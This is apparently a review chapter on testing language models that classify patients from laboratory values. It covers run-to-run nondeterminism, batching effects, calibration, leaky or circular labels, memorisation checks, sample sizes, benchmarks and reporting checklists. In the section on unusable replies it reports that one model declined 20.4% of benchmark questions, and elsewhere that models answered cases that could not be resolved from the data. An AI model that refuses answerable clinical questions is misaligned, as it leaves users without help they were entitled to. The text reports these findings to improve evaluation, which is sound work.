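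The two studies are compatible. A correction based on 50 or 100 patients is imprecise, but the imprecision hardly matters if the original risks are wrong by 29 points. If they are wrong by only one or two, the correction can add more error than it removes. Uncorrected language models often give risks that are far too high, so even a small local sample will probably help at first. To rely on the exact percentages, a hospital needs several hundred patients, and it should set some of them aside to check the corrected risks.

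The correction applies to one combination of model, prompt, task and patient group. When Lee and colleagues fitted a similar correction on medical exam questions and applied it to diagnostic case reports, the ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.11. Changing the prompt can also raise the ECE, because it can shift the model's probabilities while the correction stays fixed.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested, outside medicine, a confidence threshold meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%. Rewording the prompt in a formal style kept the error rate within this limit, at 7.8%, but asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 20.3%. A new threshold, fitted to answers from the reasoning prompt, lowered it to 6.7%.

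## Does the same patient get the same answer twice?

Recalibrating a model's percentages only helps if the model gives about the same percentage each time it is run on the same patient. The percentage often changes slightly between runs, which hardly matters for a patient far from the decision threshold but can change the label of a patient close to it.

### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation is random sampling. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time.

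In practice, the same patient won't always get the same answer. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

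The same patient can get different answers because of rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. A patient's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences can change the chosen token when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the numerical noise was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. When the model gives a one-word answer, this mostly limits changed answers to borderline patients. A model that reasons first writes many more tokens, and one early change can alter everything after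 it.

Yeh and colleagues suggest this as a reason DeepSeek R1 was the least repeatable model in their kidney-drug study, but they didn't test it. They could rule out switching between hosting companies as a cause, because each model ran on a single provider, apart from one Gemini call.

A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the same request can reach a different model a few months later. Web interfaces such as ChatGPT's put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, and the company can revise these at any time. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, which used questions about HIV treatment, found small differences between platforms but didn't isolate the effect of hidden instructions. There seems to be no good measurement of that effect on patient classification.

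The answer for one patient can also depend on which other patients are in the same request. This effect can be much larger than that of rounding errors.

### The knee arthritis study

In *Performance of a Large Language Model for Predicting Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes*, a study of knee arthritis, Li (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on the records of 111 patients. The model scored their symptoms, graded the damage visible on imaging, and predicted how both would look six months later. Li reports two high intraclass correlations between runs, 0.98 and 0.97, but the runs agreed exactly for only 35 patients (31.5%) in one case and 7 (6.3%) in the other.

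The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from differences between patients:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{patients}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{patients}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 6.5 points for patients' average scores and 1.2 points for repeated runs on the same patient. The ICC is 42.25 / (42.25 + 1.44), or 0.97. But if the model gives whole numbers, all three runs will match for only about 6% of patients. A typical patient might get 41, 42 and 43. These invented figures are close to Li's second pair of results, so the high correlation and the low agreement are compatible.

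The ICC also depends on how much the patients differ from one another. If their scores varied twice as much, the ICC would rise to 0.99 without the model becoming any more repeatable. It falls when the cases are very similar, even if the model is equally repeatable. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how language models explain childhood obesity, reports ICCs from −0.40 to 0.43 and notes that a negative value doesn't mean the output is random.

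Exact agreement is the measure that matters if the model outputs a category, such as "high risk". If a threshold converts a score into a label, researchers need to count how many patients change label between runs. A high intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) shows that the runs put patients in nearly the same order, but patients near the threshold can still change label. Exact agreement counts scores of 41 and 42 as a disagreement even if the threshold is 60 and the label stays the same.

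DeepSeek worked from interview records and imaging reports in this study, so its repeatability on tables of laboratory values could be better or worse. Heston and Lewis (2024) found the same general pattern earlier in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*. They had ChatGPT-4 score simulated patients five times. Its scores correlated highly with two standard heart-risk scores, but it did not classify patients consistently.

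### How often the label flips

Suppose a model's output for one patient averages 53%, the decision threshold is 50%, and the standard deviation between runs is 5 points. The average is 3 / 5 = 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, about 27% of runs will fall below 50% and give the other label. Two runs on this patient will therefore disagree about 40% of the time (2 × 0.27 × 0.73).

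The other label appears in 2% of runs for a patient who averages 60%, compared with half of runs for a patient who averages exactly 50%. The number of unstable labels in a clinic therefore depends on both the model and how many patients are near the threshold.

The closest real test used questionnaire scores. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, gave models each student's sex, age and 12 scores for anxiety and other symptoms. The models estimated the probability that the student would screen positive on a separate depression questionnaire, and the researchers counted an estimate of 50% or more as a positive prediction. They sent each of 2,258 students' records ten times at a temperature of 0.1.

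GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent results for 23.6% of the students and Gemini 3 Flash for 1.5%, counting unusable replies as inconsistent. This difference did not show in their accuracy. In another group of students, the two models had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative students) of 0.732 and 0.730. The prompts included two solved examples for GPT and four for Gemini, so the gap in consistency may not be due to the models alone. Lowering the temperature to 0 did not clearly remove GPT's inconsistency in a subset of 400 students.

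The number of runs matters when comparing such figures. A patient whose label flips in one run out of ten on average has a 27% chance of appearing inconsistent over three runs and a 65% chance over ten.

### Other patients in the same request

Some of the studies described earlier put many patients in one request. Njei and colleagues sent GPT-4 batches of 20 in their liver study, and Kuo and colleagues submitted all 435 haemorrhage patients together. The model's answer for the twelfth patient in a batch can be influenced by the other patients' data and by its own eleven earlier answers.

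In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured this influence in October, though not on patients. They had models rate the harmfulness of social-media comments, grade short science answers against a reference answer, and guess the star ratings of reviews, with 2,000 items per task. Each model judged every item alone and in three random batches of 25, at the equivalent of temperature 0. They then converted the ratings into yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an answer was correct.

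The table shows the share of decisions that changed when an item moved from one random batch to another.

| Model | Harm | Grading | Stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% | 9.1% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% | 10.3% | – |
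| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 5.9% | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% | 10.6% | – |

For the five smaller models, rounding errors changed only 0.5% to 2.1% of the harm and grading decisions. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. In one example, Qwen3-4B graded a correct answer as correct when the answer was alone, as partly correct in two batches, and as correct in a third. The model's confidence was at least 85% each time.

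Batching changed AUROC little. For the smaller models, the difference from the single-item figure was between −0.033 and +0.010. The share of flagged items sometimes changed much more. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments as harmful when given them one at a time and 31% in batches.

Xie and Alanwar also found that the order of the other items in the batch had the largest effect, followed by the item's own position. The choice of items had a smaller effect, accounting for 11% to 22% of the difference between batches on the statistical scale they used. Both the model's earlier answers and the other items' text affected its decisions. Editing the earlier answers while keeping the items the same changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the other items' text while keeping the earlier answers changed 9% to 26%.

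Smaller batches helped only a little. With fifty items in a request, 12% to 23% of harm and grading decisions differed from those made when each item was sent alone. With five items, 9% to 16% differed.

These were all open models with at most 32 billion parameters, but a proprietary model shows a similar effect. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026), Hida, Ribeiro and Hida had GPT-5-mini decide which studies to include in five literature reviews. Batching changed 1.3% to 14.0% of its decisions, depending on the review. In one review, apparently with a Llama model, batching raised the overall score (F2, which gives extra weight to sensitivity) from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it corrected only 29 decisions and made 85 worse.

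The closest evidence from medical records comes from *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), where each batch contained several questions about trial eligibility rather than several patients. On one set of 952 decisions, batching corrected 48 of a Qwen model's errors and introduced 27 new ones. Some of these changes could be ordinary run-to-run variation, because there was only one run with batching and one without.

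Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with rows of patient data. The effect may be small for rule tasks, since star ratings were both the easiest of the three tasks and the most stable. Predicting a liver scan result from blood values is more ambiguous, so the answers may vary more, as they did in the harm and grading tasks. For example, a model might give a patient with a platelet count of 135 a higher risk after 19 healthy patients than after 19 with cirrhosis. If so, results from a batched study wouldn't necessarily apply to a clinic that submits one patient at a time. Sending the same batch again in the same order wouldn't reveal the other patients' influence, because it would be the same both times.

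### Remedies and their costs

Putting one patient in each request removes the influence of other patients' data. Researchers use batches mainly because they are cheaper. If the instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each patient's row takes up 100, a request with one patient uses 1,100 input tokens, while a batch of 25 shares the instructions and uses 140 per patient.

Caching removes most of this difference, because the provider stores the repeated instructions and charges less for them in later requests. Xie and Alanwar report that Anthropic and OpenAI charge at most a tenth of the normal price for cached text with current models. A single-patient request then costs the equivalent of about 200 tokens, ignoring the reply and the initial cost of storing the instructions. For caching to work, the instructions must come before the patient's data and meet a minimum length, which ranges from 512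 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

Another remedy is to run each patient several times and combine the answers. For the patient who averages 3 points above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 5, these are the chances of ending up with the other label:

| Runs | Majority of labels | Mean of percentages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 18% | 15% |
| 5 | 13% | 9% |
| 9 | 7% | 4% |

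The mean works better because a majority vote treats 51% and 80% as the same answer. Both methods multiply the cost by the number of runs, and neither helps a patient whose average is exactly at the threshold. The table assumes that the runs' errors are independent.

Classifying patients in batches repeatedly and taking the majority answer is a poor substitute for classifying each patient separately. When Xie and Alanwar put each batch in nine different orders and took the majority, 52% to 60% of the label changes between batches remained. When they placed every item in fifteen different random batches, the majority still differed from the single-item decision for 8.4% to 17.8% of items, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for one batch. Batching had shifted many of the answers consistently in one direction, which averaging can't correct.

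Lowering the temperature does no harm, but it may help little if the temperature is already low. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, eight model configurations gave the same diagnosis at temperatures of 0 and 0.1 in 97.5% of 1,536 comparisons. Some providers also let users set a seed, a starting number that makes the random choices repeatable. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls sampling but not the numerical differences between servers.

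Many providers offer fixed model versions, which prevent silent updates until the provider retires them. The eating-disorder researchers used fixed versions of Claude, but the provider retired those versions before the researchers could compare temperatures, so they had to leave Claude out of that comparison.

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same version indefinitely and install software that performs the additions in the same order however many requests arrive together. With such software, all 1,000 of the Feynman replies were identical. But in a Thinking Machines Lab test with a smaller model, the software increased the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with a later version of the software.

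### Why repeatable answers can still be wrong

The short FIB-4 program shown earlier is perfectly repeatable, but it makes the same mistake whenever the platelet count is in the wrong unit. A language model that has learned an outdated cut-off can be just as consistent.

Repeatability isn't a reliable sign of a better model either. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* asked five models about 60 cases, three times each. Llama-3-8B, a small, old model, gave the same recommendation in all three runs for every case. GPT-5 did so for 95% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 90%. Recommendations from different models matched only 79% of the time.

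A temperature of 0 can hide uncertainty. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 51% and "No" 49%, it will answer "Yes" nearly every time at temperature 0, just as it would if "Yes" had a probability of 99%. At a temperature of 1, about half of the answers would be "No", so repeating the question would reveal the uncertainty.

In the knee study, the forecasts were inaccurate despite the high correlations between runs. DeepSeek's predictions of the six-month symptom score were off by 5.9 to 6.6 points on average, compared with 3.9 for a rheumatologist. Assuming that every patient's score would stay the same gave an average error of 5.4.

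## How should a language model be tested on this task?

Researchers can measure a language model's repeatability without knowing any patient's diagnosis, but they need correct diagnoses to measure its accuracy. Many of the faults in published tests come from how researchers produced those diagnoses or from leaking information about them to the model. Most of these faults inflate the model's measured accuracy.

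### Labels made from the inputs

In a rule task, researchers should calculate the correct answer from the values the model receives. They should not do this in a prediction task, because a model can then score well just by imitating the formula behind the labels. The liver study probably had this flaw.

A circular label also penalises a method that improves on the formula. If the Stockholm labels had required an elevated FIB-4, a model that correctly flagged the 27 patients with a stiff liver and a normal score would have had those flags counted as false alarms.

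Researchers can quickly check whether a formula was used to make the labels by scoring the formula itself against them. FIB-4 usually has an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 against a liver scan, so a value of 0.97 would suggest that the labels were based partly on FIB-4. Researchers can avoid this problem with a reference standard that doesn't use the model's inputs, such as the scan alone. When the definition of a disease includes blood values, they can leave those values out of the prompt, as Kabir and Munira did with the kidney measurements.

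### Diagnoses hidden in the prompt

A prompt can also reveal the diagnosis. If one field shows that the patient takes metformin, the model can guess diabetes without relying much on blood sugar, because doctors prescribe metformin mainly for diabetes. Missing values can be informative too, because doctors order some tests only when they suspect a disease, so "not measured" suggests that they didn't suspect it. The order of the patients can also matter if a researcher sends their records in batches from a file that lists the ill ones first.

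Leaks also raise the scores of trained models, sometimes by more than they raise a language model's, because a trained model can learn from past patients what a missing test means. Testers can remove leaks by deciding when a clinic would use the prediction and deleting everything recorded after that moment. They can also check a suspicious field by running the model on that field alone. If the model does nearly as well as it does with the whole row, the field is probably a leak.

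### Patients that the model has already seen

Language models train on much of the public web, which includes popular medical data sets with their outcomes. The diabetes data set of 768 women, which both Hegselmann and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used, has been public for decades. A language model that has memorised some rows can recall the outcome instead of predicting it. This gives it an unfair advantage over a model trained without the test patients.

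A researcher can check for memorised rows by pasting part of the file into the prompt and asking for the next row. Patients are usually listed in arbitrary order, so the next row can't be worked out from the earlier ones, and a model that reproduces it exactly has almost certainly seen it. The researcher can also hide one value in a row and ask the model to fill it in. A model could guess a blood pressure of 70 without having seen the row, so the hidden value should be harder to guess, such as the family-history score in the diabetes data, which has three decimal places.

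A model that fails these tests may still have memorised something, since it might recognise a patient without being able to recite the row. Evaluators can also change the values by amounts too small to matter medically, such as a glucose of 147 instead of 148. A large drop in accuracy would suggest memorisation. Replacing the column names with codes is a worse test because it also removes the medical meaning, which Bigan and Dufour found was the source of the models' advantage.

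None of this is as good as using data that the model can't have seen, either because the hospital never published them or because they appeared after the model's training ended.

### Picking the best result

Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts on the same 100 patients, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 75%. Each measured accuracy will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. If those variations were independent, the best of the ten prompts would score 82% on average, and the researcher would report a gain of seven points that doesn't exist. In practice, the scores are correlated because the same patients tend to be easy or hard for every prompt. With a correlation of 0.75, the false gain is about three points.

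Choosing a decision threshold or the best of several models on the test patients has the same effect. Researchers can avoid this by making these choices with one group of patients and reporting results from another. A hospital with 300 labelled patients might use 100 to choose the prompt and threshold, then test the final version on the other 200. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) specifies that test patients must not overlap with those used for training, tuning or choosing a model. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, defining testing as an unseen evaluation "performed once".

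### Baselines from other patients

Comparing a language model with FIB-4 is informative only if both are tested on the same patients, with the same input values and the same reference standard. FIB-4 predicted a liver stiffness of at least 8 kPa with an AUROC of 0.74 in Edmonton and 0.58 among Americans with likely fatty liver disease. A language model with an AUROC of 0.66 in a third group of patients would appear better or worse than FIB-4, depending on which of these figures it was compared with.

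A baseline can also be weak because it was trained on too few patients for its number of variables, or because nobody tuned it. This usually favours the language model, since researchers tend to put more effort into the method they are studying. The comparison should include three baselines that take very little work: any published clinical score for the disease, a logistic regression on a handful of variables, and giving every patient the same answer.

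### How many patients are enough?

The usual 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity *p*, measured in *n* patients with the condition, is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 32 ill patients and a sensitivity of 84%, as in the liver study, the second term is 0.127, so the interval runs from about 71% to 97%. The model could therefore be missing more than one ill patient in four, or almost none. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples, runs from 68% to 93% for 27 of 32. The study's 130 healthy patients don't narrow either interval, because sensitivity depends only on the ill ones.

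To narrow the interval to 5 points either side, a study would need about 207 ill patients. If 20% of patients have the condition, that means testing about 1,035 people, and if 5% have it, more than 4,100. Halving the width takes four times as many patients.

### AusClinBench

The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that a model has reached a required standard. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models between July and October on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and who should receive a vaccine. The model fills in a fixed form, and a program, rather than a second model, checks every field against an answer key. An answer counts only if all the fields match. This method would work well for rule tasks, although the questions don't involve classifying patients from laboratory values.

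The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly (92.7%, interval 87.1% to 96.0%). Under Epstein's rule, a model passes only if the whole interval is above the required 95% and fails only if the whole interval is below it, so the result was undecided. GPT-6 Astra Pro would have needed at least 136 correct answers to pass. Epstein would need about 350 questions to show that a model that consistently scores 92.7% falls short of 95%.

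Epstein originally set the standard at 90% and raised it after seeing earlier results. That is normally a serious fault, but here both standards are inside the interval, so the result is undecided either way.

The result also depends on a perfect answer key. If two of the leading model's 127 correct answers had matched errors in the key, the model would have failed. At least one answer in the key was wrong. It concerned how long a teenager should take preventive antibiotics after rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong. Epstein corrected the key and rescored the stored replies. The ability to rescore is a good reason to keep every raw reply.

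Agreement between models isn't a reliable way to find errors in an answer key. On one billing question, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source. An answer key for a rule-based task needs a dated source for each cut-off and, ideally, a second person to check it.

Exact matching marked some correct answers wrong. Some models lost marks for "the entire limb" when the key was "entire_limb". Epstein turned nine such questions into multiple choice and retested the models. The number of cases in which a model failed even with the rule in the prompt fell from 168 to 77. Some of that drop may be because choosing an answer from a list is easier than producing one. FIB-4 bands avoid most of the matching problem because "low", "indeterminate" and "high" are the natural answers.

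Epstein asked each question with and without the text of the relevant rule. In 684 of 791 failures (86%), the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. In July, Epstein also traced the origin of 153 wrong answers, and 66% matched an older Australian rule. These results fit the evidence from the calculation benchmarks that models often lack the right rule. They also suggest a risk that models will use outdated cut-offs, such as the 2006 ones for FIB-4.

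### When the answer is neither yes nor no

Models sometimes decline to answer or write something that a program can't read. Leaving these replies out raises the score if they come mainly from difficult cases. In AusClinBench, Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions. It was right on 68.8% of those it answered but only 54.7% of all of them. (Epstein ran this model through a different service from most of the others, which may have affected how often it declined.)

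Counting every unusable reply as wrong has the opposite problem, because it treats a refusal, which a doctor can deal with, like a confident error, which may go unnoticed. Epstein therefore also reports the share of confident errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 did better on that measure than ten models with higher accuracy.

Researchers should report the number of unusable replies separately for ill and healthy patients, then calculate what the accuracy would be if all of those replies had been correct and if all had been wrong. For example, if a model gives 90 usable replies for 100 patients and 72 are correct, its accuracy is 80% on the usable replies and between 72% and 82% overall. Counting each unusable reply as a risk of 50%, as in the units-and-ranges experiment, creates many ties in the AUROC calculation.

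Sometimes the correct answer is that nobody can tell from the data. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, allow for this with four possible answers: yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous. The benchmark has 750 cases based on real records from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. One question is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The main criterion is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre or to at least 1.5 times the patient's usual level. For a patient who usually has a creatinine of 1.0, the answers would be:

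| Creatinine after the scan | On long-term dialysis | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1, then 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 1.1, then 1.2 | No | No |
| 1.2 only | No | Not enough data |
| 1.1, then 1.4 | Yes | Medically ambiguous |

One high creatinine value is enough for a "yes", but a "no" needs more evidence than one normal value because the level might have risen later. Dialysis makes the case ambiguous because creatinine then no longer reflects how well the patient's own kidneys work.

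Chatrath and colleagues measure two kinds of error. Over-commitment is the share of unresolvable cases in which the model answers yes or no. Over-abstention is the share of resolvable cases that it leaves open. A test needs both measures, since a model that never commits would have a perfect over-commitment score. All 16 systems they tested had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention, and their overall accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Similarly, in AusClinBench, models made a recommendation in 82% of their answers to five vaccine questions for which the guideline makes none.

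The systems in CliniCARE-Bench had to search the records for the data themselves, so these scores may understate what they could do with a complete row. The reference answers mostly came from a majority vote among three models. Two of those, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested, so the answers probably favour them. Clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 majority answers they checked, but they had read the models' reports before deciding. Yeh and colleagues guarded against a similar bias in their kidney-drug study by leaving Claude out of the test, because they had used a Claude model to write the patients.

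A researcher could easily apply the same idea to table rows by deleting the ALT value from some patients' rows, so that the correct FIB-4 band becomes "not enough data". In a prediction task, a calibrated risk of 40% already expresses the uncertainty, so it makes sense to reserve "not enough data" for rows that lack an important value.

### An experiment with four prompts

Epstein always supplied the correct rule, so AusClinBench can't show whether a model would follow a wrong one. The kidney-drug study closely examined patients on either side of a cut-off but used the same prompt throughout. The experiment below would separate the possible effects of a stated cut-off. It needs about 300 patients who have had both blood tests and a liver scan. A large referral centre should have enough, since in Calgary 414 patients were in the highest FIB-4 band alone.

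Every prompt contains the patient's age, platelets, AST and ALT, with units, and asks whether the patient is likely to have a liver stiffness of 8 kPa or more. The model must answer yes or no. Only one sentence differs:

- **No cut-off:** nothing added.
- **Correct cut-off:** "Answer yes if the FIB-4 score is above 2.67."
- **Shifted cut-off:** "Answer yes if the FIB-4 score is above 2.30."
- **Irrelevant number:** "This is version 2.30 of the form."

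Current guidelines don't use the shifted cut-off, so a model that applies it must have taken it from the prompt. The last prompt contains the same number without any medical meaning.

The researcher picks 60 patients from each of five ranges of FIB-4. The ranges show which cut-off a model is using:

| FIB-4 | Cut-off of 2.67 | Cut-off of 2.30 | 2006 cut-off of 3.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.90 | No | No | No |
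| 1.90 to 2.30 | No | No | No |
| 2.30 to 2.67 | No | Yes | No |
| 2.67 to 3.25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above 3.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researcher should send each patient in a separate request, five times per prompt, and use the majority answer. This takes 6,000 requests per model. The researcher should also run the first prompt a second time to see how many majority answers change by chance, which adds 1,500 requests. In AusClinBench, two identical runs of one model disagreed on 2.8% of answers. Adding the correct rule turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 0.8% of cases, so Epstein couldn't tell whether the rule had caused those errors.

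The researcher then scores the answers twice, once against the FIB-4 rule with a cut-off of 2.67 and once against the scan, and scores two baselines the same way. The first baseline, the plain FIB-4 formula, shows how well a model would predict the scan if it followed the cut-off perfectly. The second, a logistic regression on the same four values, shows roughly how much more information about the scan result those values contain. The researcher has to fit the regression and choose its decision threshold on patients who are not in the test set.

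McNemar's test suits the comparison between prompts because every prompt is tested on the same patients. It ignores patients for whom both prompts are right or both are wrong. Suppose the correct-cut-off and no-cut-off prompts give different answers for 30 patients, and the scan matches the correct-cut-off answer in 22 cases and the no-cut-off answer in 8. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 1.6% of the time (*p* = 0.016), the same as in 30 tosses of a fair coin. A split of 21 to 9 would give *p* = 0.043.

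Three comparisons are of interest: no cut-off with the correct cut-off, the correct cut-off with the shifted one, and no cut-off with the irrelevant number. For the last two, the researcher can apply the test to the yes-or-no answers themselves, counting how many switch in each direction. With more comparisons, it is more likely that one will look significant by chance. Holm's correction therefore requires the smallest *p* to be at most 0.017 (0.05/3), the next at most 0.025 and the last at most 0.05. If the comparison above had the smallest *p*, the 22 to 8 split would pass but the 21 to 9 split would not.

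These are the most informative patterns:

| Result | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| The correct cut-off raises agreement with the FIB-4 rule but not with the scan | The model follows the rule better but is no better at finding stiff livers |
| The correct cut-off raises agreement with both, up to the level of the plain formula | The answers improved, but the formula alone would do as well |
| With no cut-off, the model mostly answers "no" from 2.67 to 3.25 and "yes" above that | The model may be using the 2006 cut-off |
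| With no cut-off, the model agrees with the scan more often than the formula does | The model finds something in the values that FIB-4 misses, and stating the cut-off could make it worse |
| The shifted cut-off changes answers only from 2.30 to 2.67 | The model applies the cut-off it is given |
| The shifted cut-off changes almost nothing | The model isn't using the stated cut-off |
| The shifted cut-off changes answers in every range | Something else is going on, such as arithmetic errors or a general lean towards "yes" |
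| The irrelevant number changes more answers than the repeated run did | The number affects the answers even though it has no bearing on them |

The experiment deliberately includes many patients near the cut-offs, whereas most patients in a clinic have much lower scores, so the model's overall accuracy in the experiment won't match its accuracy in a clinic. To estimate accuracy in a clinic, the researcher has to weight the accuracy in each range by that range's share of clinic patients. Sixty patients per range is enough to show whether the answers follow a cut-off, but comparisons with the scan need all 300 and could still miss a small difference.

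### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals often ask researchers to complete a checklist for their type of study, and three are relevant here. TRIPOD+AI, from April 2024, covers prediction models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends it to language models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers diagnostic tests. The last column below follows the wording of the STARD-AI checklist.

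| | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM | STARD-AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | No item | How researchers wrote and chose them, and settings such as temperature | No item, but enough detail to repeat the test |
| Model version | No explicit item | Name, version and last training date, plus the date of use for closed models | Software version |
| Calibration | An example of a measure to report | No item | No item |
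| Decision threshold | Reasons for it, in studies that develop a model | How researchers chose it | Reasons for it, and whether they fixed it in advance |
| Sample size | A justification | Numbers of patients and outcomes | Intended size and how researchers set it |

Researchers could therefore complete TRIPOD-LLM without checking whether the model's percentages match real risks, or complete TRIPOD+AI without printing the prompt. Those who test a language model on a prediction task should use both, as Yeh and colleagues did. STARD-AI is the most useful of the three on circular labels and unusable answers, because it covers whether the people who set the reference standard could see the test results or other clinical information, and how the researchers handled indeterminate results.

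These are checklists for reporting, and Gallifant and colleagues state that theirs is not a tool for judging quality. A paper that fully describes a circular reference standard can satisfy every item and still report a meaningless AUROC.

The three checklists also leave gaps when the input is a row of numbers. TRIPOD-LLM defines classification as assigning labels to text, and its general item on preparing data doesn't mention units, rounding, field order or missing-value codes. None of the three calls for reporting the number of patients per request or whether the prompt contained cut-offs or normal ranges, even though several of these details have changed results substantially. The REFINE checklist of Mese and colleagues may be a better fit because it explicitly covers structured data and has sections on prompts, random variation and data set integrity.

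*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that checked 23 studies against the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline, found that many left out basic details of the model and the prompts. The simplest remedy is to publish one complete prompt exactly as the model received it, with an invented patient's values filled in. Readers can then see the units, field order, rounding and any stated cut-offs. Yeh and colleagues published such a prompt and logged a digital fingerprint of every prompt they sent, so they could check later whether the stored patient files still produced the same text.
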